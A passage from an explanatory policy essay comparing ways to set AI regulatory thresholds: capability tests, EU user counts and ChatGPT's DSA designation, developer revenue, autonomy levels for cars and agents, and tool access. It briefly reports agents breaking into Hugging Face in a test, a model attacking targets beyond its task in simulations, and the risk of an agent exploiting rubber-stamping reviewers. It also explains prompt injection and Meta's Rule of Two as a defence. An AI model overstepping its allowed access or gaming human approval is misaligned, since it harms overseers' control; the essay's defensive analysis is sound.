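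That division of labour is sensible, but the article assumed that the models trained with the most compute would be the most capable, and the 2026 Claude models cast doubt on that.

The alternative is to define the covered models by their capability and have a public body keep the definition up to date. The objection about cost is weaker than it looks, because a regulator could use an index of inexpensive, ordinary benchmarks to decide which models need the expensive, detailed tests for weapons. Compute would still be useful before and during training, when there is no finished model to score.

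Small companies would have a different reason to object. A compute threshold exempts most of them, but a fixed capability threshold would cover more of them as capable models become cheaper to build. It would also cover any start-up that adapted a strong open-weight model, and the public body would have to decide whether that start-up has the same duties as the original developer.

Setting oversight by test scores would also require people to run the tests. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that government agencies can hire enough experts and does not trust companies to grade themselves. Private testing firms could fill the gap, but they could have the same conflict of interest as the rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, took fees from the banks whose securities they rated and gave top grades to many bad ones. Lorica prefers the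 example of Underwriters Laboratories, which has long used independent standards to test how products fail.

METR received no compensation from Anthropic for its investigation except free use of the company's models. It still acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to AI companies. A tester with a legal right of access would not have that worry.

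## How many people use a system, and how large its maker is

The number of people who use a model measures exposure to it. A capability test does not, because it shows what the model can do in one attempt, and the result is the same whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million.

Some harms grow in proportion to the number of users. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one answer out of 100,000, and each user asks one medical question a month. Ten people a month would get dangerous advice if the chatbot had a million users, and 1,500 would if it had 150 million. A slight political slant in a chatbot's answers hardly matters if it has a thousand users, but could affect an election if it has tens of millions. Emotional dependence on a chatbot also becomes a public problem only when many people use one.

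Rare catastrophic misuse follows a different pattern, because one attacker is enough. If each user has a small chance p of being willing and able to use the system for a mass attack, then among N users:

chance of at least one attacker = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

If p is one in a million, the chance of at least one attacker is about 10% with 100,000 users, 63% with a million and more than 99.99% with ten million. Further growth adds more attackers, but by then there is almost certainly at least one. A threshold in the tens of millions of users would therefore bring in precautions against this kind of misuse far too late.

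### The 45-million rule

The best-known threshold based on number of users is in the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services. Article 33, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, applies stricter duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. If the population changes by 5% or more from its 2020 level, the European Commission must reset the threshold to 10% of the new population.

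The threshold has drifted much less than those for computers or AI models, because a limit set as a share of the population keeps its meaning when technology improves. The Commission designated 19 services in April 2023, and the total had reached 28 by August 2026, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

Designated services must assess and reduce the risks they pose to minors, mental well-being, elections and public security, among other things. They must also pay for yearly independent audits, publish a database of their advertisements and give approved researchers access to data. Most of these duties concern harms that grow with the number of users, so that number is a sensible trigger for them.

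The supervision is labour-intensive. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) says it took about 138 full-time staff and €42.6 million in 2025. There were 24 designated services at the end of that year, so this is nearly six people per service.

The law counts people who see a service's content, even if they never click on or buy anything, but it does not count how long they stay. Suppose 46 million people each use an AI search tool for five minutes a month, while 5 million people talk to an AI companion for two hours a day. The companion accounts for nearly 80 times as many hours and probably for much more dependence, but only the search tool exceeds the threshold.

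### ChatGPT's designation

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first generative AI service to enter the act's strictest tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reported that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can answer questions by searching the web.

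OpenAI's figures show how quickly an AI service can pass the threshold. The first two come from Search Engine Land, the third from Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'* (2026), the fourth from the European Commission's list of designated services, and the last from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

| Period | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
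|---|---|
| Six months to September 2024 | 11.2 million |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| Six months to September 2025 | About 120 million |
| Figure on the Commission's list at designation | 159.1 million |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million |

If the average grew at a steady rate between the second and third figures, it passed 45 million around mid-April 2025. OpenAI has until January 2027, roughly 21 months later, to comply with the extra duties. Part of the delay comes from reporting every six months and part from the Commission, which had aimed to decide in the first quarter of 2026. Over that period the service's reach roughly quadrupled.

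The figures also leave out people who use ChatGPT without searching the web. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that search users are only a portion of ChatGPT's users, and that it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function itself. They argue that OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function's risks, because the law covers systems "related" to the designated service. If that argument fails, the strictest duties could leave out many of the private conversations in which emotional dependence is most likely to develop.

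The Commission has made similar distinctions within other services. It designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because of the 51.7 million users of its Channels feature, which broadcasts to the public. It designated Snapchat for its social network rather than its private messages.

An AI system can also enter the tier through a platform that already has enough users. X reports 115.1 million users in the EU. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X's use of the chatbot Grok, partly over manipulated sexual images, without first having to count Grok's own users.

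### Disputes over the count

The online fashion shop Zalando sells its own goods and those of other sellers, and the DSA's platform rules apply only to the second business. Zalando counted about 30 million people a month as users of that business, an estimate based on other sellers' share of sales. The Commission counted everyone who visited the shop, more than 83 million.

In September 2025 the EU's General Court sided with the Commission. Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen other sellers' offers, so the Commission could assume that all of them had, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025). A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) reports that Zalando has said it will appeal. The ruling gives companies a reason to keep better records, because those that cannot tell which users to count may have to count them all. Zalando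 now reports 74.5 million monthly users for its own retail business and 26.8 million for other sellers' content, but it was still on the Commission's list in November 2026.

A&L Goodbody, a law firm, also notes that the Commission has never set an official counting method, although the DSA allows it to. Companies therefore count in different ways. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users, just enough for designation, and 132.5 million visits by people who were not logged in. One person can make many visits, so adding the two figures would not give the total number of people who use the site.

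Outside estimates don't settle such questions either. Access Now's *Mapping of Very Large Online Platforms (VLOPs)* (2023) listed Facebook's declared figure of 255 million users next to its own finding of more than 400 million. The higher figure was for Europe, which has many more people than the EU.

For Facebook, either number is far above the threshold. An exact count matters more for the yearly fee that pays for the Commission's supervision, because the fee depends partly on the number of users. The Commission charged Meta and TikTok 0.05% of their worldwide net income, according to The Star's *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* (2025). The law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec explains that the Commission did not trust the companies' inconsistent counts, so it used data from two analytics firms, SensorTower and Similarweb.

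Meta and TikTok sued, and a week after the Zalando ruling the General Court annulled the fee decisions for 2023 on procedural grounds. *Digital Services Act* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the EU, explains that the Commission had attached its counting method to the individual decisions, when it should have adopted the method in a separate, general regulation. The companies still owed a fee, so the court let the decisions stand temporarily while the Commission corrected them. The Commission appealed instead, according to MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026). By March 2026 eleven cases about the fees were pending, although every service had paid its share of the €54.8 million charged in 2025.

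A service can also leave the tier, but only after a full year below 45 million users. This rule prevents a company from avoiding the extra duties by shrinking briefly, as some international banks do at the end of the year. The Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, an adult site, in May 2025, and the extra duties lapsed four months later. Other services are close to the threshold, including XNXX, another adult site, which reports exactly 45 million users, and the gaming platform Roblox, which reports 46.6 million.

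Stripchat's departure reduced its legal duties but made the site no safer for a child who visits it. A service with fewer users needs less supervision overall because it exposes fewer people, but the danger to each remaining user is the same.

### Ten thousand business users

The EU's AI Act makes reach one of the criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk, which the Commission can do even if the model's training compute is below 10²⁵ operations. Under Annex XIII, the Commission should consider whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. Bommasani and colleagues put the threshold for this at 10,000 registered business users. The Commission can also consider the number of registered individual users, but the annex sets no threshold for this.

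It is unclear whether the Commission has ever designated a model on this basis. The criterion would be most useful for cheap models that many businesses rely on, such as small models distilled from much larger ones. Ten thousand is a low threshold in a market of 450 million people, so a popular model could reach it soon after release.

A developer can count registered customers from its own accounts, so this number is easier to verify than monthly visitors. But a florist who writes advertisements with AI and a bank that screens every loan application with it can each count as one customer. A software company that builds a model into a product for 5,000 hospitals might also register only once. The people a system affects are often not its users. If an employer uses AI to reject job applicants, the applicants bear the consequences of its mistakes but aren't counted as users.

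### The $500 million condition

American states have mostly used the size of the developer instead. California's SB 53 defines a "large frontier developer" as one that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold.

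The condition exempts young companies from the most expensive duties. Only large developers must write and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year and set up a way for employees to report concerns anonymously.

Revenue is easy to audit, and companies already calculate it for their taxes. The law includes the revenue of affiliates, so a corporation can't avoid the threshold by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. The compute condition excludes large companies that only use AI.

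But revenue measures what a company sells, and a model can be dangerous before anyone buys it. A laboratory that has raised $3 billion from investors and sells nothing would not count as large, though it could pay for about 20 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at the $140 million each estimated earlier. Smaller developers have to publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model, so a laboratory that kept its models to itself would not have to publish one. It would still have to report serious incidents, but the public would have no plan to compare them with.

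The condition also takes effect late for a company that grows quickly. A start-up whose revenue passes $500 million in March 2027 becomes a large developer only in January 2028, nine months later. AI companies can release several new models in that time, so the delay matters more for them than it would for a bank that grows by a tenth each year.

### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests basing the rules on a company's annual spending on AI research and development, or on computing. A spending threshold would include a laboratory without revenue. A company above the threshold would have duties covering all its AI work, much as financial regulators supervise a whole bank and not only its individual loans.

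They also argue that training compute will become harder to define. They ask whether developers should count a training run that failed and had to restart, or an experiment that improved nothing. If a model keeps learning after release, all the compute used to run it might count as training. If an AI system above the threshold designs a more efficient one below it, lawmakers would have to decide whether the second is covered too. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be covered in one state but not another. A company's total spending on AI computing includes all of this work, so the regulator would not have to decide which model each operation belongs to.

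Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers don't come from any one model. An employee might sabotage a company's safety systems, or a rival might steal a research method that makes training much cheaper. A rule triggered by the company's size can require the company to guard against both, even between releases. It can also cover a model during training, when Ball and Ramakrishnan think dangerous properties are most likely to arise.

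Bommasani and colleagues' doubts about developer size apply less to this proposal, because they concern generic measures such as headcount, by which even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small. Spending on AI research would rank these laboratories much higher and would leave out an old manufacturer with a few experimental chatbots.

A threshold of several hundred million dollars in research spending would fit the American companies Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind, but it could miss a company like DeepSeek. DeepSeek reported using roughly 2.8 million chip-hours to train DeepSeek-V3, which would cost less than $6 million at $2 an hour. Its total research spending was certainly higher, but could still have been below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would also cover many firms that only adapt other companies' models.

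Spending is also easier to disguise than a drone's mass. A company could classify researchers as product engineers, or pay a partner to run experiments and buy the results. A fixed amount of money also buys more computing as chips improve, so companies below the threshold can do more each year. Michigan's proposed spending thresholds would have the same problem.

Another version of company-based regulation would set up a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules bind its members by law. A 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says the US executive branch is actively considering the idea. All frontier developers would have to follow the body's rules, and a government agency would supervise it. Critics fear that the industry would control the body or that its rules would stifle innovation. The government would still have to choose a threshold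 to define "frontier developer".

### No users, or users nobody can count

Company-based rules have a clear advantage over rules based on reach because they can cover a system nobody outside the company uses. A laboratory may run its strongest model for months with only its own staff as users, and by the DSA's count that model's public reach is zero. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test, and Hugging Face was not their user. Exposure in that case depended on which computers the agents could get into, which a count of users does not measure.

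SB 53 requires large developers, which it defines partly by revenue, to write a plan explaining how they govern internal use of their frontier models. A laboratory with less than $500 million in revenue can use an equally capable model internally without writing such a plan.

Open-weight models have many users, but nobody can count them. The number of downloads is a poor substitute because people can pass on copies, one engineer may download the same model fifty times for testing, and a single download may be used to build a service for a million people.

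Regulators could ask the larger companies that host open-weight models how many customers use each one. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that governments may need this kind of market monitoring, because developers often lack the information. The counts would still leave out private copies, including those run by people who want to misuse the model and have good reason to avoid companies that keep records.

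A model's total reach can be unclear even when each service has good user figures. If 1,000 companies each build a chatbot on the same open-weight model and each has 100,000 users, up to 100 million people depend on that model. Each chatbot has far fewer than 45 million users, but a flaw in the weights could affect all of them at once, and the model's developer cannot recall the copies.

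## Levels of autonomy, from cars to AI agents

Two AI agents that run on the same model and serve the same number of users can still differ in autonomy. One might wait for a person's approval before every step, while the other works overnight unattended. Carmakers have used numbered levels of autonomy for more than a decade, and some regulators use them to decide which duties apply. Researchers now propose similar scales for AI agents.

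### Six levels of driving automation

SAE International, an association of engineers, first published the standard scale for car automation in 2014. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides driving into several jobs and sorts systems by whether a person or the system does each one.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and reacts | Who takes over if something goes wrong |
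|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system share the work | Driver | Driver |
| 2: Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3: Conditional automation | System | System | A person, when the system asks |
| 4: High automation | System | System | System |
| 5: Full automation | System | System | System |

A Level 4 system drives only under certain conditions, such as on motorways or in one part of a city, while a Level 5 system can drive anywhere a typical driver could.

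The most important legal line is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road all the time, even while the car steers itself. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching but must be ready to take over.

The manufacturer assigns a feature's level based on what it designed the feature to do and what it expects of the person in the car. SAE International says levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and that no set of tests could conclusively verify one. Someone who falls asleep while a Level 3 system drives still counts as the person ready to take over. A police officer can weigh a drone, but would have to consult the manufacturer to find out a car's level.

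The level applies to the feature in use, not the whole car. One car might have cruise control at Level 1, a traffic-jam system at Level 3 and automatic parking at Level 4.

### How the levels entered the law

SAE International based most of its levels on a 2013 German report about the legal consequences of automation. Its standard imposes no requirements, and SAE warns that the numbers don't rank systems by merit or sophistication. But one stated purpose of the standard was to help lawmakers define which vehicles a rule covers, and lawmakers have used it that way.

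Some American states define an "autonomous" vehicle as one at roughly Level 3 or above. California requires companies to get a permit before testing such vehicles on public roads. In August 2026, Aurora and Kodiak received the state's first permits to test autonomous trucks, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

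A higher level of automation can also remove a legal requirement. In June 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, said it was dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in fully automated vehicles (Claims Journal, *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles*, 2026).

### Tesla and the California permit

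In 2020, Tesla began letting some customers try Full Self-Driving, software that could steer and control speed on city streets. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wanted to know whether it needed a permit. According to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021), Tesla replied that the software was at Level 2 and would stay there even in its final release. Tesla also wrote that the software could not recognise or respond to static objects, emergency vehicles or construction zones, among other things.

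Under SAE International's standard, a company testing a feature designed for Level 4 can't call it Level 2 just because a test driver is supervising. Tesla avoided this problem by saying, in a December 2020 letter quoted by The Deep Dive, that it did not expect changes that would "shift the responsibility for the entire DDT to the system". DDT, the dynamic driving task, is the standard's term for steering, controlling speed and reacting to traffic.

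Emails from the California DMV (2021) show that officials met Tesla about the feature that March. The officials accepted that it was at Level 2 and said Tesla would seek permits before operating anything at Level 3 or above. Tesla was also telling the public that it was developing cars capable of full automation, so the feature's level depended on which statement of Tesla's intentions the DMV accepted.

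Tesla had good grounds for the label, since a car that might not notice a fire engine needs an attentive driver. But the same weakness is a reason to supervise the company more closely while its customers test the software on public roads. Yet the permit rules left Tesla out, because they applied only to companies that said their cars could drive without supervision.

Improving a Level 2 system can make it more dangerous. Suppose the software makes a serious mistake every 1,000 miles and drivers catch 99% of the mistakes, so there is a crash every 100,000 miles. Suppose a new version makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but drivers come to trust it and catch just 80%. Crashes would happen twice as often, once every 50,000 miles, and the system would still be at Level 2.

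The California DMV eventually acted under a different law. In *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), it announced that Tesla's marketing had used the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleadingly. According to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), Tesla avoided a suspension of its licences because it stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and had already made clear that "Full Self-Driving" requires driver supervision.

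Tesla also discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. According to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), this steered owners toward the more advanced "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which costs $99 a month. In October 2026, Tesla renamed that system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading, but kept the old name in the United States (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). A more accurate name doesn't change how the car drives, though it may make drivers pay more attention.

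### Crash reports from Level 2 upward

NHTSA set a lower threshold than California did. Since 2021, it has ordered manufacturers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems as well as those at Levels 3 to 5, so labelling its system Level 2 did not exempt Tesla. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*, the order covers crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and either someone died or went to hospital, or a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user was involved. Without the 30-second window, a manufacturer could avoid reporting a crash if its software switched itself off just before impact.

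NHTSA found that even some companies had confused the levels, reporting Level 2 systems as automated driving systems (the term for Levels 3 to 5) and vice versa.

The public has also learned little from the reports about why cars crashed. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes with Teslas that had stopped in traffic lanes with driver assistance on, and says Tesla redacted the reasons. In October, a redacted report confirmed that driver assistance was on when a Tesla crossed a median and killed a man, according to *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026). A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more cases from federal filings. Outsiders can't tell from redacted records whether the system caused a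 crash or was only on at the time.

The order also covers a growing share of new cars. By the 2025 model year, about half of new American vehicles offered Level 2 steering and speed control, so a reporting duty for an unusual technology will soon apply to most new cars. Critics say a programme of that size needs a formal rule with public consultation. NHTSA planned to propose one in late 2025, but the order was due to expire in April 2026, and in May the agency was still seeking to reinstate the reporting requirement for another three years (NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*). Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports mandatory reporting.

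The autonomy level of Tesla's newest car is harder to dispute. The two-seat Cybercab visibly has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can act as the driver. Tesla began commercial service with it in Austin on September 3, 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards, including whether Tesla had decided that some did not apply (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)). By mid-November, Tesla was selling the car to selected customers, according to Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026).

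### Five levels for AI agents

AI agents have no steering wheel, so any autonomy scale for them has to describe what people do while the agent works. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper names its five levels after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
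|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice, but the user can't take over directly |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can only read its logs or shut it off |

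Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from its capability. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At Level 1, the user finds the sources and the agent suggests search terms. At Level 5, the same agent searches, analyses data and writes the whole report.

Companies can already use these levels to sort their own agents. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts them and calls for stricter governance at higher levels.

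The level numbers are not standard, though. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is a "consultant" at Level 2 and a "collaborator" at Level 3. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the collaborator at Level 2 and the consultant at Level 3. A law that mentioned "Level 3 agents" would have to specify which scale it meant.

A "user" in Feng and colleagues' scheme can also be another AI agent. An agent at Level 4 might therefore get all its approvals from a second agent, with no person involved. If a tier is meant to ensure human oversight, the rule has to require a human user.

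### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent can operate. The body could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. The process has three steps:

1. The developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level.
2. The certifier runs its own private tests.
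3. If the results match the evidence, the certifier issues a certificate for that model, those tools and that environment.

The developer has to renew the certificate if any of these change. Giving the agent access to a database, for example, could create new situations in which it should ask for approval.

Feng and colleagues suggest testing agents by giving them tasks with no human help at first, then adding help in stages until they reach a set success rate. An agent that reaches the rate alone is at Level 5, and one that reaches it only once a person grants approvals is at Level 4. This is an improvement on the system for cars, where the manufacturer's own statement is enough to set the level.

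This test can fail to distinguish an incompetent agent from a restrained one. A careless agent that never asks for permission and fails half its tasks would score below Level 5 because it needs help to pass. But it acts without supervision as much as a better agent does, and probably does more damage.

### Autonomy as one of several dimensions

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapted the car levels into a six-step scale and added three dimensions. Efficacy is how much an agent can change its surroundings, with changes to the physical world counting for more than changes to a simulation. Goal complexity is how well an agent can break a task into parts and balance them, and generality is how many kinds of task it can do. They scored four systems, with 5 as the highest score.

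| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude get the same autonomy score, even though AlphaGo can do nothing worse than lose a game and Claude can control a web browser. A threshold based on autonomy alone would therefore put them in the same tier. The other three dimensions distinguish them, but all four scores are expert judgments. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also note that a system's profile can change considerably with its tools and setting.

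### How much autonomy people give agents

The most detailed measurements of autonomy in real use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company timed each turn of Claude Code, its programming agent, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users had joined. The rise was smooth even when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that it came partly from users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks.

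Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for everything in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

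That may be right, but the figures don't show how well the users were watching. Users most often interrupted to add technical information or correct the agent, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. If that share also holds for experienced users, they did this in only about 3% of turns. Other interruptions, such as those by users who wanted to do the next step themselves, had little to do with safety.

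Anthropic also analysed 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones, so oversight was less common on tasks where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

The company had Claude rate groups of similar actions for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. Routine checks of whether a computer system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A rule based only on autonomy would require closer supervision of the routine checks than of the retrieval of medical records.

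These measurements cover only one company's models, and nearly half of the customers' actions were in software engineering. Claude classified the actions and sometimes marked human involvement where there was none, so the true share of actions with human involvement is probably below 73%. Anthropic could not link customers' actions into complete sessions or tell whether some were only tests. It also sells the agent, so it stands to gain if governments follow its advice not to require approval of every action.

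The length of a turn would make a poor legal threshold. Anthropic offers a mode in which one of its models writes 2.5 times as fast. If the model spent the whole turn writing, a 45-minute turn would take only 18 minutes in this mode, with no more supervision than before. METR's time horizons would not help, since they measure only task difficulty.

Outsiders can collect such data too. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by the software company Jellyfish Research, measures Claude Code's turns using the tool's activity records and data from GitHub, where programmers store code. An inspector could do the same, but would need access to the records of each business that uses the agent.

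### One agent under three settings

Suppose a shop uses a coding agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, two of which would do damage. The shop can require a person to approve every action, approve them in batches of 50 before they take effect, or approve nothing. The share of mistakes the person catches depends on how carefully they look, so the table includes two versions of the setting where they approve every action. All the figures are invented.

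| Setting | Time per approval | Mistakes caught | Total time per day | Harmful actions that get through per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action approved, carefully | 10 seconds | 90% | 2 hours 47 minutes | 0.2 |
| Every action approved, by habit | 1 second | 10% | 17 minutes | 1.8 |
| Batches of 50 approved | 5 minutes | 70% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 0.6 |
| No approval | None | None | None | 2 |

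The model, its training compute, its test scores and its number of users are the same in every row. Only autonomy changes, and it can make a tenfold difference to the harm, which is a strong argument for including it in a rule.

But the first two rows have the same setting and would get the same certificate, although nine times as many harmful actions get through in the second. Approving every action by habit is barely safer than requiring no approval, and it lets through three times as many harmful actions as careful review in batches. A rule that ranked the settings by how often a person clicks "yes" would put the careless organization in a lower tier than the careful one.

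Users could realistically start approving requests out of habit. A later study by Anthropic, covering about 400,000 sessions, reports that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week. At one request a minute, that would be 1,200 approvals a week. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping as an open problem for Level 4 agents, and warn that an agent with its own aims could exploit a bored user to get risky actions approved. Anthropic's article reports how often people turn approvals off, but not how often they refuse requests when approvals are on.

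A regulator could measure how well reviewers catch an agent's mistakes by slipping harmless fake ones into the requests and counting how many they catch, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. The result would be a better guide to the chance of failure than the agent's official level. The business that uses the agent would have to provide it, since the developer doesn't choose the reviewers.

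That business can also change the setting in seconds. An inspector may find every action waiting for approval in the morning, and the shop may turn approvals off at lunch. A log that the shop can't edit would record the change, which a certificate issued months earlier would miss. The shop could then be required to have extra safeguards, such as automatic backups, whenever the log shows the agent running without approval.

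## What a system is allowed to touch

A shop that stops approving its AI agent's actions risks much more if the agent can issue refunds than if it can only draft product descriptions. The difference is tool access, meaning what a system is connected to and allowed to act on.

### How tools turn advice into action

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer writes software that scans the text for requests in an agreed format, such as a request to open a web page or run a program. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. It also stores the passwords, so the operator (the business running the agent) can grant or withdraw access without changing the model.

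Suppose a firm asks a model to deal with an overdue invoice. The mistakes it can make depend on its tools, even though its weights and training compute stay the same. Without tools, it can draft a bad letter, but someone may catch the errors before sending it. With an email account, it can send the letter to the wrong customer. With access to the firm's bank, it can pay the invoice twice.

Some developers have measured how much tools add to a model's ability. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its o4-mini model scored 92.7% on that year's AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and 99.5% when it could run code. In July 2025, xAI reported that Grok 4 answered 25.4% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, without tools and 38.6% with code and web search. Some of Grok 4's gain may come from looking up answers rather than working them out, but an attacker could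 also use search. A regulator who tested a model without tools could therefore put it in too low a tier.

The same behaviour can be harmless or dangerous depending on what an AI system's tools connect to. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Another AI model simulated the result of every action, so no real person or company was affected.

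### What an inspector could record

Tool access has no natural unit like the gram, but an inspector could record four facts about a system: what kinds of tools it has, whether people can undo its actions, what valuable things it can reach, and whether text from outsiders can steer it.

| Kind of tool | What the system can do | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Search and reading | Look up web pages or files | Nothing to undo, unless private data leaks |
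| Code in a sealed environment | Calculate and test programs | Yes, by wiping the environment |
| Editing files or records | Change what a business relies on | Yes, if there are backups |
| Email, forms and public posts | Contact or mislead people | Rarely, once someone has read the message |
| Payments | Spend or move money | Sometimes, if the bank acts quickly |
| Physical equipment | Move a robot or open a valve | Often not |

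Less than 1% of the agent actions in Anthropic's study seemed irreversible, so a rule could require a person's approval for irreversible actions and exempt the rest.

For money, an inspector can even calculate a number:

largest loss = limit per payment × payments per hour × hours before someone notices

In a hypothetical case, an agent that can make 20 payments an hour of up to $500 each could lose $240,000 between daily reviews. If the bank capped its spending at $2,000 a day, it could lose at most that much. A spending cap is about the closest equivalent AI has to a drone's mass, because it is a single number that is directly linked to harm and that the bank can confirm. But it covers only money. For personal data, the nearest equivalent is the number of people whose records the agent can read, which is a poor measure of how sensitive those records are.

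Outside text matters because a model can treat it as instructions. In a prompt injection, someone hides a command in a web page or email, and an agent that reads either one may follow the command. An agent that handles only its operator's files is much less exposed to this attack than one that reads messages from strangers.

### Singapore's framework and Meta's Rule of Two

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework asks organisations to consider factors such as whether an agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether its actions can be undone. It advises giving each agent only the access it needs and having people approve high-stakes actions. The framework is voluntary and sets no numerical thresholds, so two firms could assess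 the same agent differently.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025 as a defence against prompt injection, is closer to a threshold. It asks whether an agent can do each of three things in a single session:

- process text or other input from untrusted sources
- reach sensitive systems or private data
- change something or communicate with the outside world

An agent may work unsupervised with any two of these. If it needs all three, a person must supervise it, or the operator must have another reliable way to check its actions. An agent that reads strangers' emails and the company's files but can't send anything out has no obvious way to leak the files, whatever an attacker tells it to do.

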